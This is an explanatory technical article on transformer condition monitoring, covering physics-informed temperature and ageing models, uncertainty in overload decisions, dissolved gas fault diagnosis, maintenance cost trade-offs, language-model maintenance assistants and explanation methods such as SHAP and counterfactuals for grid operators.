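Between the two ends there are no oil readings, so the heat equation has to fill the gap:

k ∂²T/∂x² + q = ρc ∂T/∂t

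q = P₀ + K²μ − h(T − T_air)

The first term is the heat arriving from neighbouring oil, where k is the oil's thermal conductivity. The second term, q, is the heat the transformer produces minus the heat it loses to the air. In q, P₀ is the core loss, μ is the winding loss at full load, and h measures how easily heat escapes. The right-hand side is the heat the oil stores, where ρ is the oil's density and c is its heat capacity.

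Software calculates the slopes of the network's output and subtracts one side of the equation from the other. The remainder, r, is zero wherever the output obeys the equation. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = λ_data × average of (T − T_measured)² + λ_heat × average of r²

In the 2024 study, Ramirez and colleagues used 8,640 data points at the ends of the tank and calculated r at 115,200 random points. They then added the IEC's winding term to the oil temperature and applied the IEC ageing formula. The network therefore replaces only the oil temperature calculation in the standard method.

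The weights λ have to balance quantities in different units. If λ_data is 1 and λ_heat is one millionth, a remainder of 1,000 counts as much as a temperature error of 1 °C. The best version in the 2024 study gives every point its own weight and updates it at each step:

λᵢ ← 0.999λᵢ + 0.001|rᵢ| / |r|_max

A point that always has the largest remainder approaches a weight of 1, while a point with a tenth of that remainder approaches 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the network fits the heat equation worst.

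### Results from four days at one solar plant

Aizpurua's tutorial shows the temperature errors as maps. The figures come from studies that Aizpurua wrote with Ramirez and others, using 5,760 one-minute readings from Sierra Brava. One of the later studies, *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Reliable Transformer Prognostics* (Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues, 2025), adds an estimate of uncertainty.

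| What the researchers measured | Compared with | Best physics-informed model | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in oil temperature, 2024 | Numerical solution of the heat equation | 2.8 °C | 4 °C and 5.3 °C with other weighting methods |
| Error in life used, 2024 | Fibre-optic sensors in the winding | 4.2% | 9.98% with the IEC equations |
| Largest error in life used, 2025 | Numerical solution of the heat equation | 4.06% (Bayesian) | 14.22% and 14.57% with simpler networks |

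The comparison with fibre-optic sensors is the strongest evidence, because the sensors measured the winding temperature independently of any model. But the transformer was lightly loaded. Based on the sensor readings, it used 7.65 minutes of life in four days, as much as if its hot spot had stayed at about 41 °C. Reducing the error from 9.98% to 4.2% therefore changes the estimate by less than half a minute. The study is a fair test of the method on a cool transformer, but it provides little evidence of how the method performs near 110 °C, where engineers most need an ageing estimate.

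Comparisons with the numerical solution are weaker evidence, because they mainly test whether the network has solved the heat equation. The 2025 model's average estimate was 8.96 minutes of life, close to the numerical solution but 17% above the fibre-optic figure. The sensors may explain some of that gap, because they sit at only three heights and could miss the hottest point.

A conventional solver also took 26 seconds on this problem, while the Bayesian network took 13 minutes to train and another eight to produce its results. Ramirez and colleagues expect networks to compare better on detailed two- or three-dimensional models, where conventional solvers slow down.

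The network described here takes only height and time as inputs, while load and air temperature enter through the training loss, so it must be retrained for a new day's load. Aizpurua writes that physics-informed networks generalise to unseen loads and weather, but the four-day test does not establish this for the method.

The tutorial's first part has a clearer example of how field conditions can weaken a good result. A tap changer is the switch that adjusts a transformer's voltage, and a neural network identified the stages of its operation from sound with over 98% accuracy on new recordings. In tests with real noise, background humming interfered with the network, and the recordings had to be cleaned first.

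### Separating noise from lack of knowledge

A Bayesian neural network gives a range of temperatures instead of the single temperature an ordinary neural network gives. Training finds a probability distribution for each weight rather than one value. The software then produces the range by drawing many sets of weights from these distributions and running the network once with each set.

Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, split the resulting uncertainty in two. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from imperfect sensors and random variation, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't reduce it. Lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to settle what the model should be, so more data can reduce it. In their network, each run predicts a temperature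 Tₖ and a noise variance σₖ², and

total variance = average of σₖ² + variance of Tₖ

Suppose three runs predict 118, 120 and 122 °C, each with a noise variance of 9. The variance between the predictions is about 2.7, so the total variance is about 11.7 and the standard deviation is 3.4 °C. Most of the uncertainty is noise, so a better sensor would help more than another month of readings.

The researchers tested the split by adding artificial noise of 2%, 4% and 6% to the load and temperature readings. The noise part grew with each increase and the other part stayed almost the same, as they should. Their network's typical oil-temperature error was 1.09 °C, compared with 2.55 °C for a plain physics-informed network.

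They compared it with dropout, a method that needs less computation and switches off random parts of an ordinary network to see how much the output varies. Both methods gave similar averages for the transformer life used, 8.83 and 8.65 minutes. The largest standard deviation was 1.48 minutes for the Bayesian network and 13.09 minutes for dropout, which is larger than the average estimate and leaves an engineer with almost no basis for a decision.

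### Deciding whether to allow an overload

The range can change a decision. In a hypothetical case, an operator asks to overload a transformer for four hours to avoid disconnecting customers. The company wants to keep the hot spot at or below 130 °C because very hot paper can release gas bubbles that make the insulation fail immediately. The model predicts 120 °C. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and last all four hours.

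| | Standard deviation 3 °C | Standard deviation 8 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 130 °C | 0.04% | 11% |
| Average life used | 11 hours | 14 hours |
| Life used in a 1-in-20 bad case | 17 hours | 37 hours |
| Highest prediction that keeps the chance at 1% | 123 °C | 111 °C |

The engineer can approve the request with the narrow range, but with the wide one has to reduce the overload until the model predicts 111 °C, or shorten it so that the oil has less time to heat up. The operator then has to find the remaining capacity elsewhere, perhaps by redispatch.

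A single request uses up 37 hours of the transformer's life, which hardly matters because it is about 0.02% of a normal life, though such losses do matter when overloads become routine. For one hot afternoon, the engineer should look mainly at the chance of breaching the temperature limit.

What to do next also depends on why the range is wide. If a sensor is noisy, the company can repair it. If the model has never had data from such a hot day, the engineer can approve a smaller overload first and compare the measured oil temperature with the prediction as the oil heats up. An engineer given only a single figure of 120 °C would have no reason to take either step.

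### How far physics makes the estimate trustworthy

Aizpurua says one benefit of these networks is that they ensure predictions comply with the physical laws built into them. This claim is too strong, because the heat equation is only a soft constraint here. Predictions can also satisfy the equation closely and still be wrong if the equation describes the transformer badly.

The Sierra Brava model treats the tank as a single vertical line with uniform heating and ignores the flow of oil, as the 2024 study acknowledges. In a real transformer, flowing oil carries much of the heat. The model's assumption that oil at the bottom of the tank is at air temperature is also doubtful, because that oil is normally warmer than the air when the transformer is loaded. At the top, training pulls the network's prediction towards the sensor reading. If the sensor reads 6 °C too low, the heat equation will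 spread the error smoothly down the tank, and the resulting temperatures will still look plausible.

Cooling faults are harder to catch. *Virtual Temperature Sensors in Power Transformers Using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) notes that the cooling arrangement, such as natural or fan-driven air flow, significantly affects a transformer's temperatures and the load it can carry. If a fan fails, h falls, and a temperature forecast that still uses the old value will be too low. A blocked oil duct inside the winding is harder still to catch, because it can raise the hot spot by several degrees while the top oil barely changes, and the model calculates the winding's extra temperature from load alone.

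Companies can detect some of these faults by making a second prediction of top-oil temperature from load and weather alone. A growing gap between this prediction and the sensor reading suggests a cooling fault or a bad sensor. The check would still miss the blocked duct, so transformers that often run hot need fibre-optic sensors in the winding.

The loss weights add another source of error. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, a systematic review by Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), found that most researchers fix these weights or tune them by trial. If λ_heat is too small, the network fits the sensor data at the expense of the heat equation, and if it is too large, the reverse happens. Ramirez and colleagues (2025) set the weights by hand and note that tuning is difficult when nobody knows the true temperatures inside the tank. In the 2026 study, doubling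 the number of points for the heat equation from 10,000 to 20,000 tended to make the predicted ranges worse.

A range that is too narrow may be more dangerous than no range, because an engineer who relies on it may run the transformer closer to its limit. In the 2025 study, the ranges from the Bayesian network the researchers chose contained only about 32% of the reference temperatures. They call the network well calibrated, but even a range of one standard deviation either side should contain about 68%. When they added noise, the share fell to about 22%. The dropout network needed less computation and was less accurate, but its ranges contained 71%.

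In the overload example, suppose the model gives a standard deviation of 3 °C when the true figure is 8 °C. The engineer approves a predicted 123 °C believing that the chance of exceeding 130 °C is 1%, when it is really 19%. The model could understate the uncertainty even more in conditions outside its training data. The networks sampled by the Bayesian method are all trained on the same heat equation, so if that equation is wrong on a very hot day, their predictions may all be close to the same wrong temperature. Engineers should therefore check how often past measurements fell inside the predicted ranges, separately for hot days and high loads, and widen the ranges where too few did.

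Remaining-life estimates are the hardest to test, because few records run from first use to failure. None of the Sierra Brava studies followed the transformer to the end of its life. They calculated reference ageing by applying the IEC formula to measured or simulated temperatures, so their results would not reveal an error in the formula. For example, the formula includes only temperature, although water and oxygen also speed up ageing. The 2024 study adds that the heat equation may fit less well as the insulation deteriorates, which is when the estimate matters most. Companies could collect better evidence by measuring the strength of the insulating paper in transformers they scrap and comparing it with the model's estimate.

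Evidence from other equipment is of limited use for transformers. Braun and colleagues read 212 studies of physics-informed models for equipment health in full and found 129 relevant. These studies consistently report better predictions than conventional baselines, but most concern batteries and bearings. Of the 13 that used a physics penalty to predict future deterioration, two included transformers. Only a minority compared a model with an identical one without the physics, so it is often unclear whether the physics caused the improvement. Most evidence that the models generalise comes from conditions within the range of the training data.

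Field data are also scarce. In 2024, Ramirez and colleagues wrote that most applications of physics-informed networks used synthetic data and very few used inspection data to solve practical problems. Braun and colleagues found no study that linked accuracy gains to better maintenance decisions or lower costs.

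## Turning a fault diagnosis into a maintenance decision

A heat equation can estimate how fast a transformer's insulating paper ages, but it cannot detect a loose connection or a spark inside the tank. Both faults leave gases in the oil, and dissolved gas analysis can suggest which fault produced them. The engineer must still choose whether to take another sample, derate the transformer, inspect it or replace it.

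### Which faults make which gases

Heat and electrical discharges break oil molecules apart, and the energy of the fault determines which gases the fragments form. Gently overheated oil produces methane and ethane, and hotter oil also produces ethylene and hydrogen, as *On-Line Condition Monitoring using Computational Intelligence* (2007) explains. Arcing adds acetylene. Overheated paper gives off carbon dioxide, and carbon monoxide at higher temperatures.

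Healthy transformers also produce some gas, so engineers first check whether there is a problem. *Transformer Health Monitoring Using Dissolved Gas Analysis* (Walker, Al Rashdan and Agarwal, 2022) turned the 2019 guide from the engineering association IEEE into software that compares gas levels and rates of increase with limits for the transformer's age. The software returns "healthy", "watch" or "warning", and only a warning leads to a fault diagnosis. In five years of data from a nuclear power plant, one transformer spent much of the time at "warning" because its methane was rising too fast. The diagnosis was overheating below 300 °C.

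Ratio rules are the older way to identify a fault. The IEC's standard uses the ratios of acetylene to ethylene, methane to hydrogen, and ethylene to ethane. If the first is below 0.2, the second above 1 and the third above 4, the fault is overheating above 700 °C. But a sample with ratios of 0.05, 0.8 and 5 matches none of the standard's fault types, because its methane-to-hydrogen ratio is slightly too low for overheating and its acetylene-to-ethylene ratio is too low for arcing. *Probabilistic Prognostics and Health Management of Power Transformers Using Dissolved Gas Analysis* (Kashiwagi, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) notes that ratio rules often give no clear answer when a fault is mixed or still developing.

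The Duval triangle avoids such gaps. Michel Duval of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec developed it in the 1960s from thousands of gas results and diagnoses. It uses each gas's share of the total for methane, ethylene and acetylene:

share of a gas = 100 × its concentration / (CH₄ + C₂H₄ + C₂H₂)

The three shares give a point in a triangle with seven zones:

| Zone | Fault |
|---|---|
| PD | Partial discharge, which does not bridge the whole insulation |
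| T1 | Overheating below 300 °C |
| T2 | Overheating from 300 to 700 °C |
| T3 | Overheating above 700 °C |
| D1 | Sparking, a low-energy discharge |
| D2 | Arcing, a high-energy discharge |
| DT | A mixture of overheating and discharge |

The triangle has no zone for a healthy transformer, so it assigns a fault to every sample. The check on levels and rates therefore has to come first.

### One transformer in the triangle

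The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Transformer Diagnostics* (2003), a guide for staff at its hydroelectric plants, works through two samples from one of its transformers. Concentrations are in parts per million (ppm).

| Gas | First sample | Second sample | Increase | Share of second sample | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 142 | 192 | 50 | 52% | 36% |
| Ethylene | 84 | 170 | 86 | 46% | 62% |
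| Acetylene | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 230 | 369 | 139 | 100% | 100% |

With so little acetylene, the zone depends on ethylene's share of the gas. A share of 20% to 50% means T2, and a higher share means T3, a hotter fault. The total gas in the second sample therefore gives T2, but the increase since the first sample gives T3. The guide tells engineers to use the increase, because gas that was already in the oil dilutes the evidence of recent changes. However, a misprint in the guide gives ethylene's share of the increase as 46%. Plotting that figure would give T2, although the three shares would then add up to only 84%.

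The ratio of carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide is 11.7 in the second sample and 57 for the increase since the first. A low ratio would suggest overheated paper, but neither figure is low enough to cause concern. The fault is probably a bad connection at the bottom of a bushing (the insulated terminal through the tank wall), a bad contact in the tap changer or a problem with the core's earth connection. Staff can probably repair any of these on site, so the diagnosis would justify an inspection but not a replacement.

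The Bureau of Reclamation also warns against diagnosing from a single analysis, because someone may have mishandled or mislabelled the sample.

### Learned classifiers and the rules around them

A classifier trained on gas concentrations from transformers with known faults can return a probability for each fault type. These probabilities are useful near the edge of a zone. If the ethylene share rises from 49% to 51%, the triangle switches from T2 to T3, while the classifier's output might only move from T2 being slightly more likely to T3 being slightly more likely. Aizpurua writes that learned boundaries can improve accuracy, but that neural networks tend to overfit when training data are scarce, as they are for transformer faults.

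Expert rules can compensate for some of this scarcity. They can supply features, which are inputs calculated from the raw data. *Transformer fault diagnosis using an efficient simulation-driven variational quantum classifier* (2026) gives its classifier each sample's coordinates in the Duval triangle and in the Duval pentagon, which uses five gases, so the model does not have to learn which gas shares matter from a few hundred cases. *Optimized Fuzzy Logic Approach with the IEEE Key Gas Method* (2026) instead uses written gas rules as the model itself, with gradual rather than sharp boundaries, and then checks the paper insulation with the ratio of carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide.

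Bayesian networks, which Aizpurua has also used for gas diagnosis, link each fault to its symptoms with probabilities that experts can supply. Suppose engineers believe that 80% of faults in one type of transformer are overheating and 20% are arcing. They expect high acetylene in 10% of overheating cases and 90% of arcing cases. If a sample then shows high acetylene, the probability of arcing is

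(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

An engineer who disagrees with one of these figures can change it and see how the answer changes, but cannot do the same with the weights of a neural network.

A rule outside the model can also override its output. The most important such rule concerns acetylene. The Bureau of Reclamation says to take a transformer out of service immediately if acetylene keeps rising, because the tank may explode and spread burning oil. A classifier that returns "overheating, 80%" should not be able to cancel that rule.

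When a rule and a classifier disagree, the engineer should first check that both used the same sample and the same measure, either the total gas or the increase. The next step is a test that can distinguish between the two faults. For example, ultrasonic sensors can detect discharges, and a winding resistance test can reveal a bad connection. Until the result arrives, it is safer to plan for the more dangerous fault. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) automates part of this work for industrial equipment. A language model receives the classifier's prediction as one input among several, checks the evidence for contradictions and requests follow-up measurements before it proposes a diagnosis.

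Kashiwagi and colleagues point out that disagreement may also mean the transformer has two faults. In that case, forcing a single answer can hide one of them. Agreement can mislead too, because a classifier that takes triangle coordinates as inputs will often agree with the triangle, which adds little independent evidence.

The probabilities themselves need checking. Kashiwagi and colleagues forecast gas levels, simulate many possible samples and estimate how likely a sample is to fall in each triangle zone. They tested the method on a 345 kV transformer in which an inspection had found paper carbonised by overheating. At one point the method gave probabilities near 100% for arcing and also for overheating between 300 and 700 °C. A sample can fall in only one zone of a triangle, so these figures cannot both be right, and an engineer who saw them would not know which fault to look for. The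 researchers report 100% accuracy, but they tested only two cases.

### How an average can hide a dangerous reading

Gas results are only part of the evidence on a transformer's condition. A health index combines them with other tests, usually as a weighted average:

H = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score for one test and wᵢ is its weight. Engineers may set the weights by judgement, often by comparing the tests in pairs. They can also derive the weights from data, for instance by giving more weight to tests whose results vary most across the fleet, though these tests are not necessarily the ones that give warning of an explosion. Fitting the weights to past failures would be better, but companies don't have enough failures to do this.

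Suppose each test scores from 0 (worst) to 10, and the gas score is the plain average of seven gases. Acetylene is rising fast and scores 0, while the other six gases score 10, so the gas score is 8.6. Gas has a weight of 30% in the index, and all the other tests score 9. The index is then

0.3 × 8.6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.9

Without the acetylene, the index would be 9.3. The acetylene reading warrants immediate shutdown but lowers the index by only 0.4, so the transformer would rank above many whose only problem is age.

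Under the gas limits in the Bureau of Reclamation's guide, the worst single gas can set the transformer's condition, whatever the total. The limits come from a 1991 IEEE standard that has since changed, but the principle is still useful. In the two-sample example, the ethylene level alone puts the transformer in the third of four conditions. This approach causes more false alarms, since one bad measurement can make a sound transformer look faulty. A company can keep the average for long-term replacement budgets, where it works reasonably well, and show the worst reading beside it for safety decisions.

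### Why most alerts may be false

Serious faults are rare, so even a good model can raise mostly false alerts. The following figures are illustrative. Of 1,000 transformers, 10 have a serious developing fault. A model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The engineer receives about 59 alerts, 9 of them for real faults. Each alert has only a 15% chance of being right, even though the model catches 90% of faults. One faulty transformer raises no alert.

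A second test makes the remaining alerts more reliable. Suppose it also catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 10% of healthy transformers. About 13 alerts remain, of which 8 are real, so the chance that an alert is right rises to 62%. The test also clears about 45 transformers, one of which probably has a serious fault. A cleared transformer still has a 2% chance of a serious fault, twice the fleet average, and needs more frequent sampling for a while.

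This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A second oil sample can reveal that the first bottle was mislabelled, but it will repeat an error that comes from the oil itself. For example, some modern oils release gas below 200 °C even when the equipment has no fault. An electrical or ultrasonic test is less likely to share the first oil test's errors.

### Choosing between sampling, derating, inspection and replacement

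Suppose an inspection costs €100,000, including the outage, and a failure in service costs €10 million. A real fault has a 5% chance of causing a failure before the next planned outage. If an inspection would find and remove any fault, the expected loss it prevents after the first alert is

0.15 × 0.05 × €10 million = €75,000

The expected loss is less than the cost of the inspection, so the engineer should arrange a second test. If that test is positive, the expected loss rises to about €310,000 and the inspection is worthwhile.

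The decision to inspect a transformer can change with the cost of a failure or of the outage needed for the inspection, even if the evidence of a fault stays the same. If the transformer is a city's only supply and a failure would cost €50 million, an inspection is worthwhile after the first alert. In a heatwave, taking the transformer out of service might leave the grid without N-1 security, and the operator might need €300,000 of redispatch to restore it. That would raise the cost of the inspection to €400,000, more than the expected loss even after two positive tests. Derating the transformer until the weather cools may be the better choice.

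| Choice | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | One unusual result, with no sign of rapid change | The fault develops before the result arrives |
| Derate | Gas production rises and falls with load | A discharge may continue at low load |
| Inspect | A second test agrees, or gas is rising fast | The outage weakens the grid, and staff may not find the fault |
| Replace | Tests or an inspection show damage that repair cannot fix | The company scraps a repairable transformer |

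The Bureau of Reclamation recommends taking oil samples at different loads to find out whether derating would help. Under its guide, staff increase sampling from yearly to daily as gas levels and generation rates rise, and start planning an outage at the third of four conditions. The expected-cost arithmetic does not apply when acetylene is rising steadily, because people near the tank could be harmed.

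Kashiwagi and colleagues also link the choice to a probability, with continued monitoring when it is low, inspection when moderate, and repair or shutdown when high. But their "failure probability" is the chance that a gas will exceed a fixed limit. In the 345 kV case, it was close to 100% at the first forecast because methane had been over the limit since the first reading, even though the level had been stable for about 100 hours. An engineer should not use this figure in a cost calculation as the chance that the transformer will fail.

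### Language-model assistants for maintenance

A maintenance engineer may need to consult years of gas results, old repair reports and several standards before deciding. Language-model assistants can gather this material. In the design Li and colleagues propose in their 2026 review, the assistant retrieves a transformer's gas and load history, records of similar faults, and the relevant clauses of maintenance standards. It can then call other software, including a calculator for the three gas ratios, a tool that recognises patterns of partial discharge, and a health-index module. It outputs fault probabilities, a ranking of repairs, and a work plan that specifies the outage and safety measures.

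The design does not specify where a person must approve the assistant's plans. It lets the assistant send them automatically to the grid company's energy-management, maintenance and dispatch systems. If a transformer is overloaded, the assistant can start extra cooling and switch on equipment that supplies reactive power. Starting fans is easy to reverse and rarely harmful, so it may not need approval. Switching reactive power changes voltages elsewhere on the grid, so the operator should make that decision. An engineer should also approve any plan to derate, open or scrap a transformer before it becomes a work order.

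The main danger, as Li and colleagues describe it, is that if the assistant misreads an alarm at the start, each tool it calls can enlarge the error, until the result is a wrong diagnosis or a wrong operation. For example, if the assistant supplies gas results from the wrong transformer, a ratio calculator will still process them correctly. Li and colleagues recommend expert rules, physical limits and error checks at several steps. It would also help to show the engineer the equipment number, sample date and gas values used in each calculation.

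There is little field evidence on maintenance advice from language models. The review lists 19 language models for the power industry, most of them Chinese, but describes no field trial of such advice. Most of the results it quotes are for narrower tasks. Jinshu, a model from the nuclear company CGN, has a recall above 95% for the top five results of specialist searches, but this measures whether it finds the right material, not whether its advice is correct. Another model classified the severity of written defect reports 8% more accurately than an older language model. CHN Energy's Qingyuan model comes closest to a practical result. Its use in predictive maintenance could cut generation costs by about 0.3%, but that figure is for power stations, not grid transformers.

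Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private assistant that Dairyland Power Cooperative in the United States launched and now offers to other rural cooperatives. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses. Stewart and colleagues suggest that actions with serious consequences may need a fallback and manual conditions, while a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation.

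### Scarce labels and unfamiliar fleets

Both classifiers and language models need examples of confirmed faults, and these are rare. Li and colleagues note that better materials and maintenance have made failures less common, leaving too few cases of some faults. *An EMD-based Method for the Detection of Power Transformer Faults* (2021) uses data from 377 transformers, of which only 21 have a T2 fault. A classifier could miss all 21 and still be 94% accurate. The data set also contains no healthy transformers, so a model trained on it would, like the triangle, diagnose a fault in every sample.

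The dataset's two sources contain different mixes of faults. High-energy arcing accounts for 43% of the 137 cases from earlier publications, but 23% of the 240 cases that came mainly from the Egyptian grid. Mild overheating accounts for 7% and 29%, respectively. Researchers may be more likely to publish dramatic faults. A classifier learns how common each fault is as well as what it looks like, so one trained on published cases may diagnose arcing too often.

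*A comprehensive analysis for wind turbine transformer and its limits* warns that a pentagon-based classifier with high validation accuracy may be biased towards published fault databases. A company should therefore test any classifier on its own transformers before relying on it, and adjust the classifier's probabilities to reflect how often each fault occurs in them.

Differences in construction cause further errors. In transformers that breathe outside air, some gases escape from the oil, which changes the gas proportions that the triangle and the classifier use. In one experiment that Kashiwagi and colleagues reanalysed, the triangle's diagnosis changed from sparking to arcing after 57 hours. Some newer transformers contain esters instead of mineral oil. *Condition Assessment Using Dissolved Gas Analysis on Transmission Power Transformers*, a University of Cape Town study, found that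 the Duval triangle and another triangle method give different results for these transformers, and that there is too little experience with such transformers to settle which is right.

### When a repair removes the evidence

Successful maintenance makes a model hard to evaluate. Suppose the company inspects all 59 flagged transformers from the earlier example and repairs the nine real faults. If the only transformer that later fails is the faulty one the model missed, the records will show no failures among the flagged transformers and one among the other 941. The model will seem to have flagged the wrong transformers, even though it found nine of the ten faults.

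Retraining on those records would worsen the problem, because the nine repaired transformers would count as healthy and the model would learn to ignore the gases that revealed their faults. Counting every alert that led to a repair as correct is no better, because staff who open a transformer usually find something to tighten or replace. Retraining would then reinforce the model's false alerts.

*Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Model in Power Equipment* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) recommends feeding results back into maintenance models, since the models perform worse as conditions change. This requires the inspector to record what was physically wrong, preferably before seeing the model's diagnosis. Gas samples taken after the repair add evidence, because a real fault should stop producing gas once it is fixed. Companies can also use planned outages to inspect a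 few transformers that the model did not flag. Without those inspections, they learn about missed faults only when a transformer fails.

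## Explaining a recommendation so that an engineer can test it

Because missed faults can stay hidden, engineers cannot judge a maintenance model by its record alone. They also need to know why it flagged one transformer but not another. An operator reviewing a proposed switching action needs the same kind of explanation but has much less time to assess it. Some models are interpretable, meaning that a qualified person can follow how they produce their output. For other models, developers add a separate explanation, which may also be wrong, so the engineer needs a way to test it.

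### Which explanation answers which question

| Question | Explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen if I do this, and if I do nothing? | Solver results for both cases | Rerun the power flow |
| Which limit drives the advice? | A counterfactual, the smallest change that would alter the advice | Make the change and request new advice |
| Which readings raised this score? | Feature attribution, such as SHAP | Change a reading and recalculate |
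| What rule does the model use? | A model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree | Follow the branches with live values |
| Has this worked before? | Similar past cases | Compare outages, switch positions and load |
| When should I doubt it? | A trace of data, assumptions and solver runs | Look for old data, missing outages and failed runs |

Showing past cases suits operators who work by recognising familiar situations, as in Klein's model. But a plan that relieved a line last summer may overload a neighbouring line today if a parallel line is out for repair, so the screen should show how the past case differs from the current one as well as how it is similar. A trace takes longer to read, but it is the best way to discover that a good model received bad data.

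### A decision tree that an operator can read

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to switch a simulated 14-node grid. They recorded its choices whenever a line passed 85% of its limit, then fitted a decision tree of if-then questions to those choices. The tree has 100 end points, each reached in at most 18 questions. The first question is which busbar a certain connection is on. One branch near the top covers 89.6% of the recorded cases, and its main action is to reconfigure substation 8.

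The tree survived 59 of 100 three-week simulations, compared with 37 for the network and three for doing nothing. This doesn't show that trees can match the best networks, because the researchers had only partly trained this one. The network also picked some of its actions at random, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state.

The tree works less well as an explanation of the network. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but the network relied mainly on line loadings, while the tree relied mainly on busbar positions. An operator who read the tree to understand the network would often predict the network's action correctly but misunderstand the reason for it. It is better to use the tree itself to produce the advice, because the operator can then read the rules behind it.

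Those rules can still be bad. In one simulation the tree briefly let a line exceed 120% of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules about busbars may fail when the same connections carry different flows. A collection of 100 larger trees performed about as well as the single tree, but its 190,628 nodes were too many for anyone to read.

### Sharing out a prediction with SHAP

When a model is too complicated to read, engineers often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The method comes from a game-theory formula for sharing winnings among players. Software adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction. With two inputs, load and air temperature, the share for load is

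φ_load = ½[v(load) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(load, air) − v(air)]

Here v is the model's average output when the software fixes the inputs in brackets and lets the others vary as they do in past data.

Suppose a model estimates the chance, in percent, that a transformer will pass its temperature limit this afternoon:

| | Mild air | Hot air |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 10 | 20 |
| High load | 30 | 60 |

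If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 30. Today the load is high and the air is hot, so the model's output is 60. Fixing only the high load gives an average of 45, and fixing only the hot air gives 40. The shares are therefore

φ_load = ½(45 − 30) + ½(60 − 40) = 17.5

φ_air = ½(40 − 30) + ½(60 − 45) = 12.5

Together they account for the 30 points between the average and today's figure, and load contributes more than air temperature.

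SHAP can recover physical relationships in favourable cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) derives the sensitivity of line flows to power injections from SHAP values. In its three-node grid, two thirds of generator 1's output flows through line 1-3. If a model had learned this exactly and the generator ran 30 MW above its average, SHAP would attribute 20 MW of the line's flow to the generator. Dividing 20 by 30 gives the sensitivity of two thirds.

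*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) ranks the current in phase A first among the six inputs of an electrical fault classifier. Phase A has no special physical role, so the ranking probably reflects the mix of faults in the data set rather than how the grid behaves.

### What goes wrong when load and temperature rise together

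In a city with a lot of air conditioning, load is high on hot days and normal on mild ones. Suppose the past data contain only those two combinations, in equal numbers. Two models can then fit the data equally well but give different outputs for combinations of temperature and load that never occurred.

| Chance in % | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild air, normal load | 10 | 10 |
| Hot air, high load | 60 | 60 |
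| Mild air, high load (never seen) | 30 | 10 |
| Hot air, normal load (never seen) | 20 | 60 |

Model A is the model from the previous example, while model B ignores load. The average output is now 35, so on a hot day with high load, SHAP divides 25 points between load and air temperature. The usual calculation, called marginal, varies each input separately, including in combinations that never occur. It attributes 15 points to load and 10 to air temperature in model A, but all 25 to air temperature in model B.

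Reducing the load is the main way an operator can cool the winding, but an engineer who read model B's attribution as causal would conclude that it won't help. The attribution correctly describes model B, which has learned the wrong cause.

A second version, called conditional, uses only combinations that occur together in the data. It gives load and air 12.5 points each in both models, even though model B doesn't use load. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the trade-off between marginal values, which follow the model's formula, and conditional values, which spread credit among related inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that marginal averaging can use impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence. Neither version measures what would happen if someone changed the load.

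Shapley values can also mislead when inputs are uncorrelated. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which exact Shapley values give credit to an input that is irrelevant to the prediction and give none to one that matters. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that even a routine choice, such as grouping ages into bands, can change the result, and that someone could exploit this to hide an input's influence. Before comparing two SHAP charts, a grid company should therefore ask the supplier how it prepared the inputs.

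Engineers can look for days that separate the two causes, such as a cold evening with high load or a hot public holiday. If there are none, they should use the transformer's heat equations to calculate the effect of a lower load instead of reading it from the chart.

### Explaining advice that comes from an optimiser

Attribution can also explain a recommended setting. Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to software that sets the pressure and speed of an ore-grinding machine in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*. They calculated how the best setting changes with each input, which took about 8 seconds instead of 363. A language model then put the numbers into words. In one example, a request for a coarser product lowered the recommended pressure by 3.5 bar and coarser ore raised it by 0.5 bar, for a net reduction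 of 3 bar.

Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine tried the explanations. They skipped the breakdown and looked for the recommendation first, and they preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Raw SHAP values meant little to them. This was informal feedback from three people, but it is probably worth following when designing a control-room screen.

The method works only when the best setting lies away from every limit, so it is a poor fit for dispatch, where a limit usually determines the answer. Counterfactuals suit dispatch better. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, consider a five-node grid whose cheapest generator produces only 233.8 MW of a possible 500. A user asks why it isn't producing at least 400. Their software solves a single optimisation to find the smallest change in demand that would bring the generator to 400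 MW, with the constraint that the new dispatch must be the cheapest for the changed demand. The answer is an increase in demand at node 3 from 140 to 190 MW.

The extra demand relieved the line between nodes 1 and 4, which would have been hard to guess. Four lines were at their limits, and a user would naturally blame the one between nodes 4 and 5, because its limit cost the most. Fritz and Bukhsh also searched previously solved cases for counterfactuals, which was much faster and worked on problems too large for the exact method.

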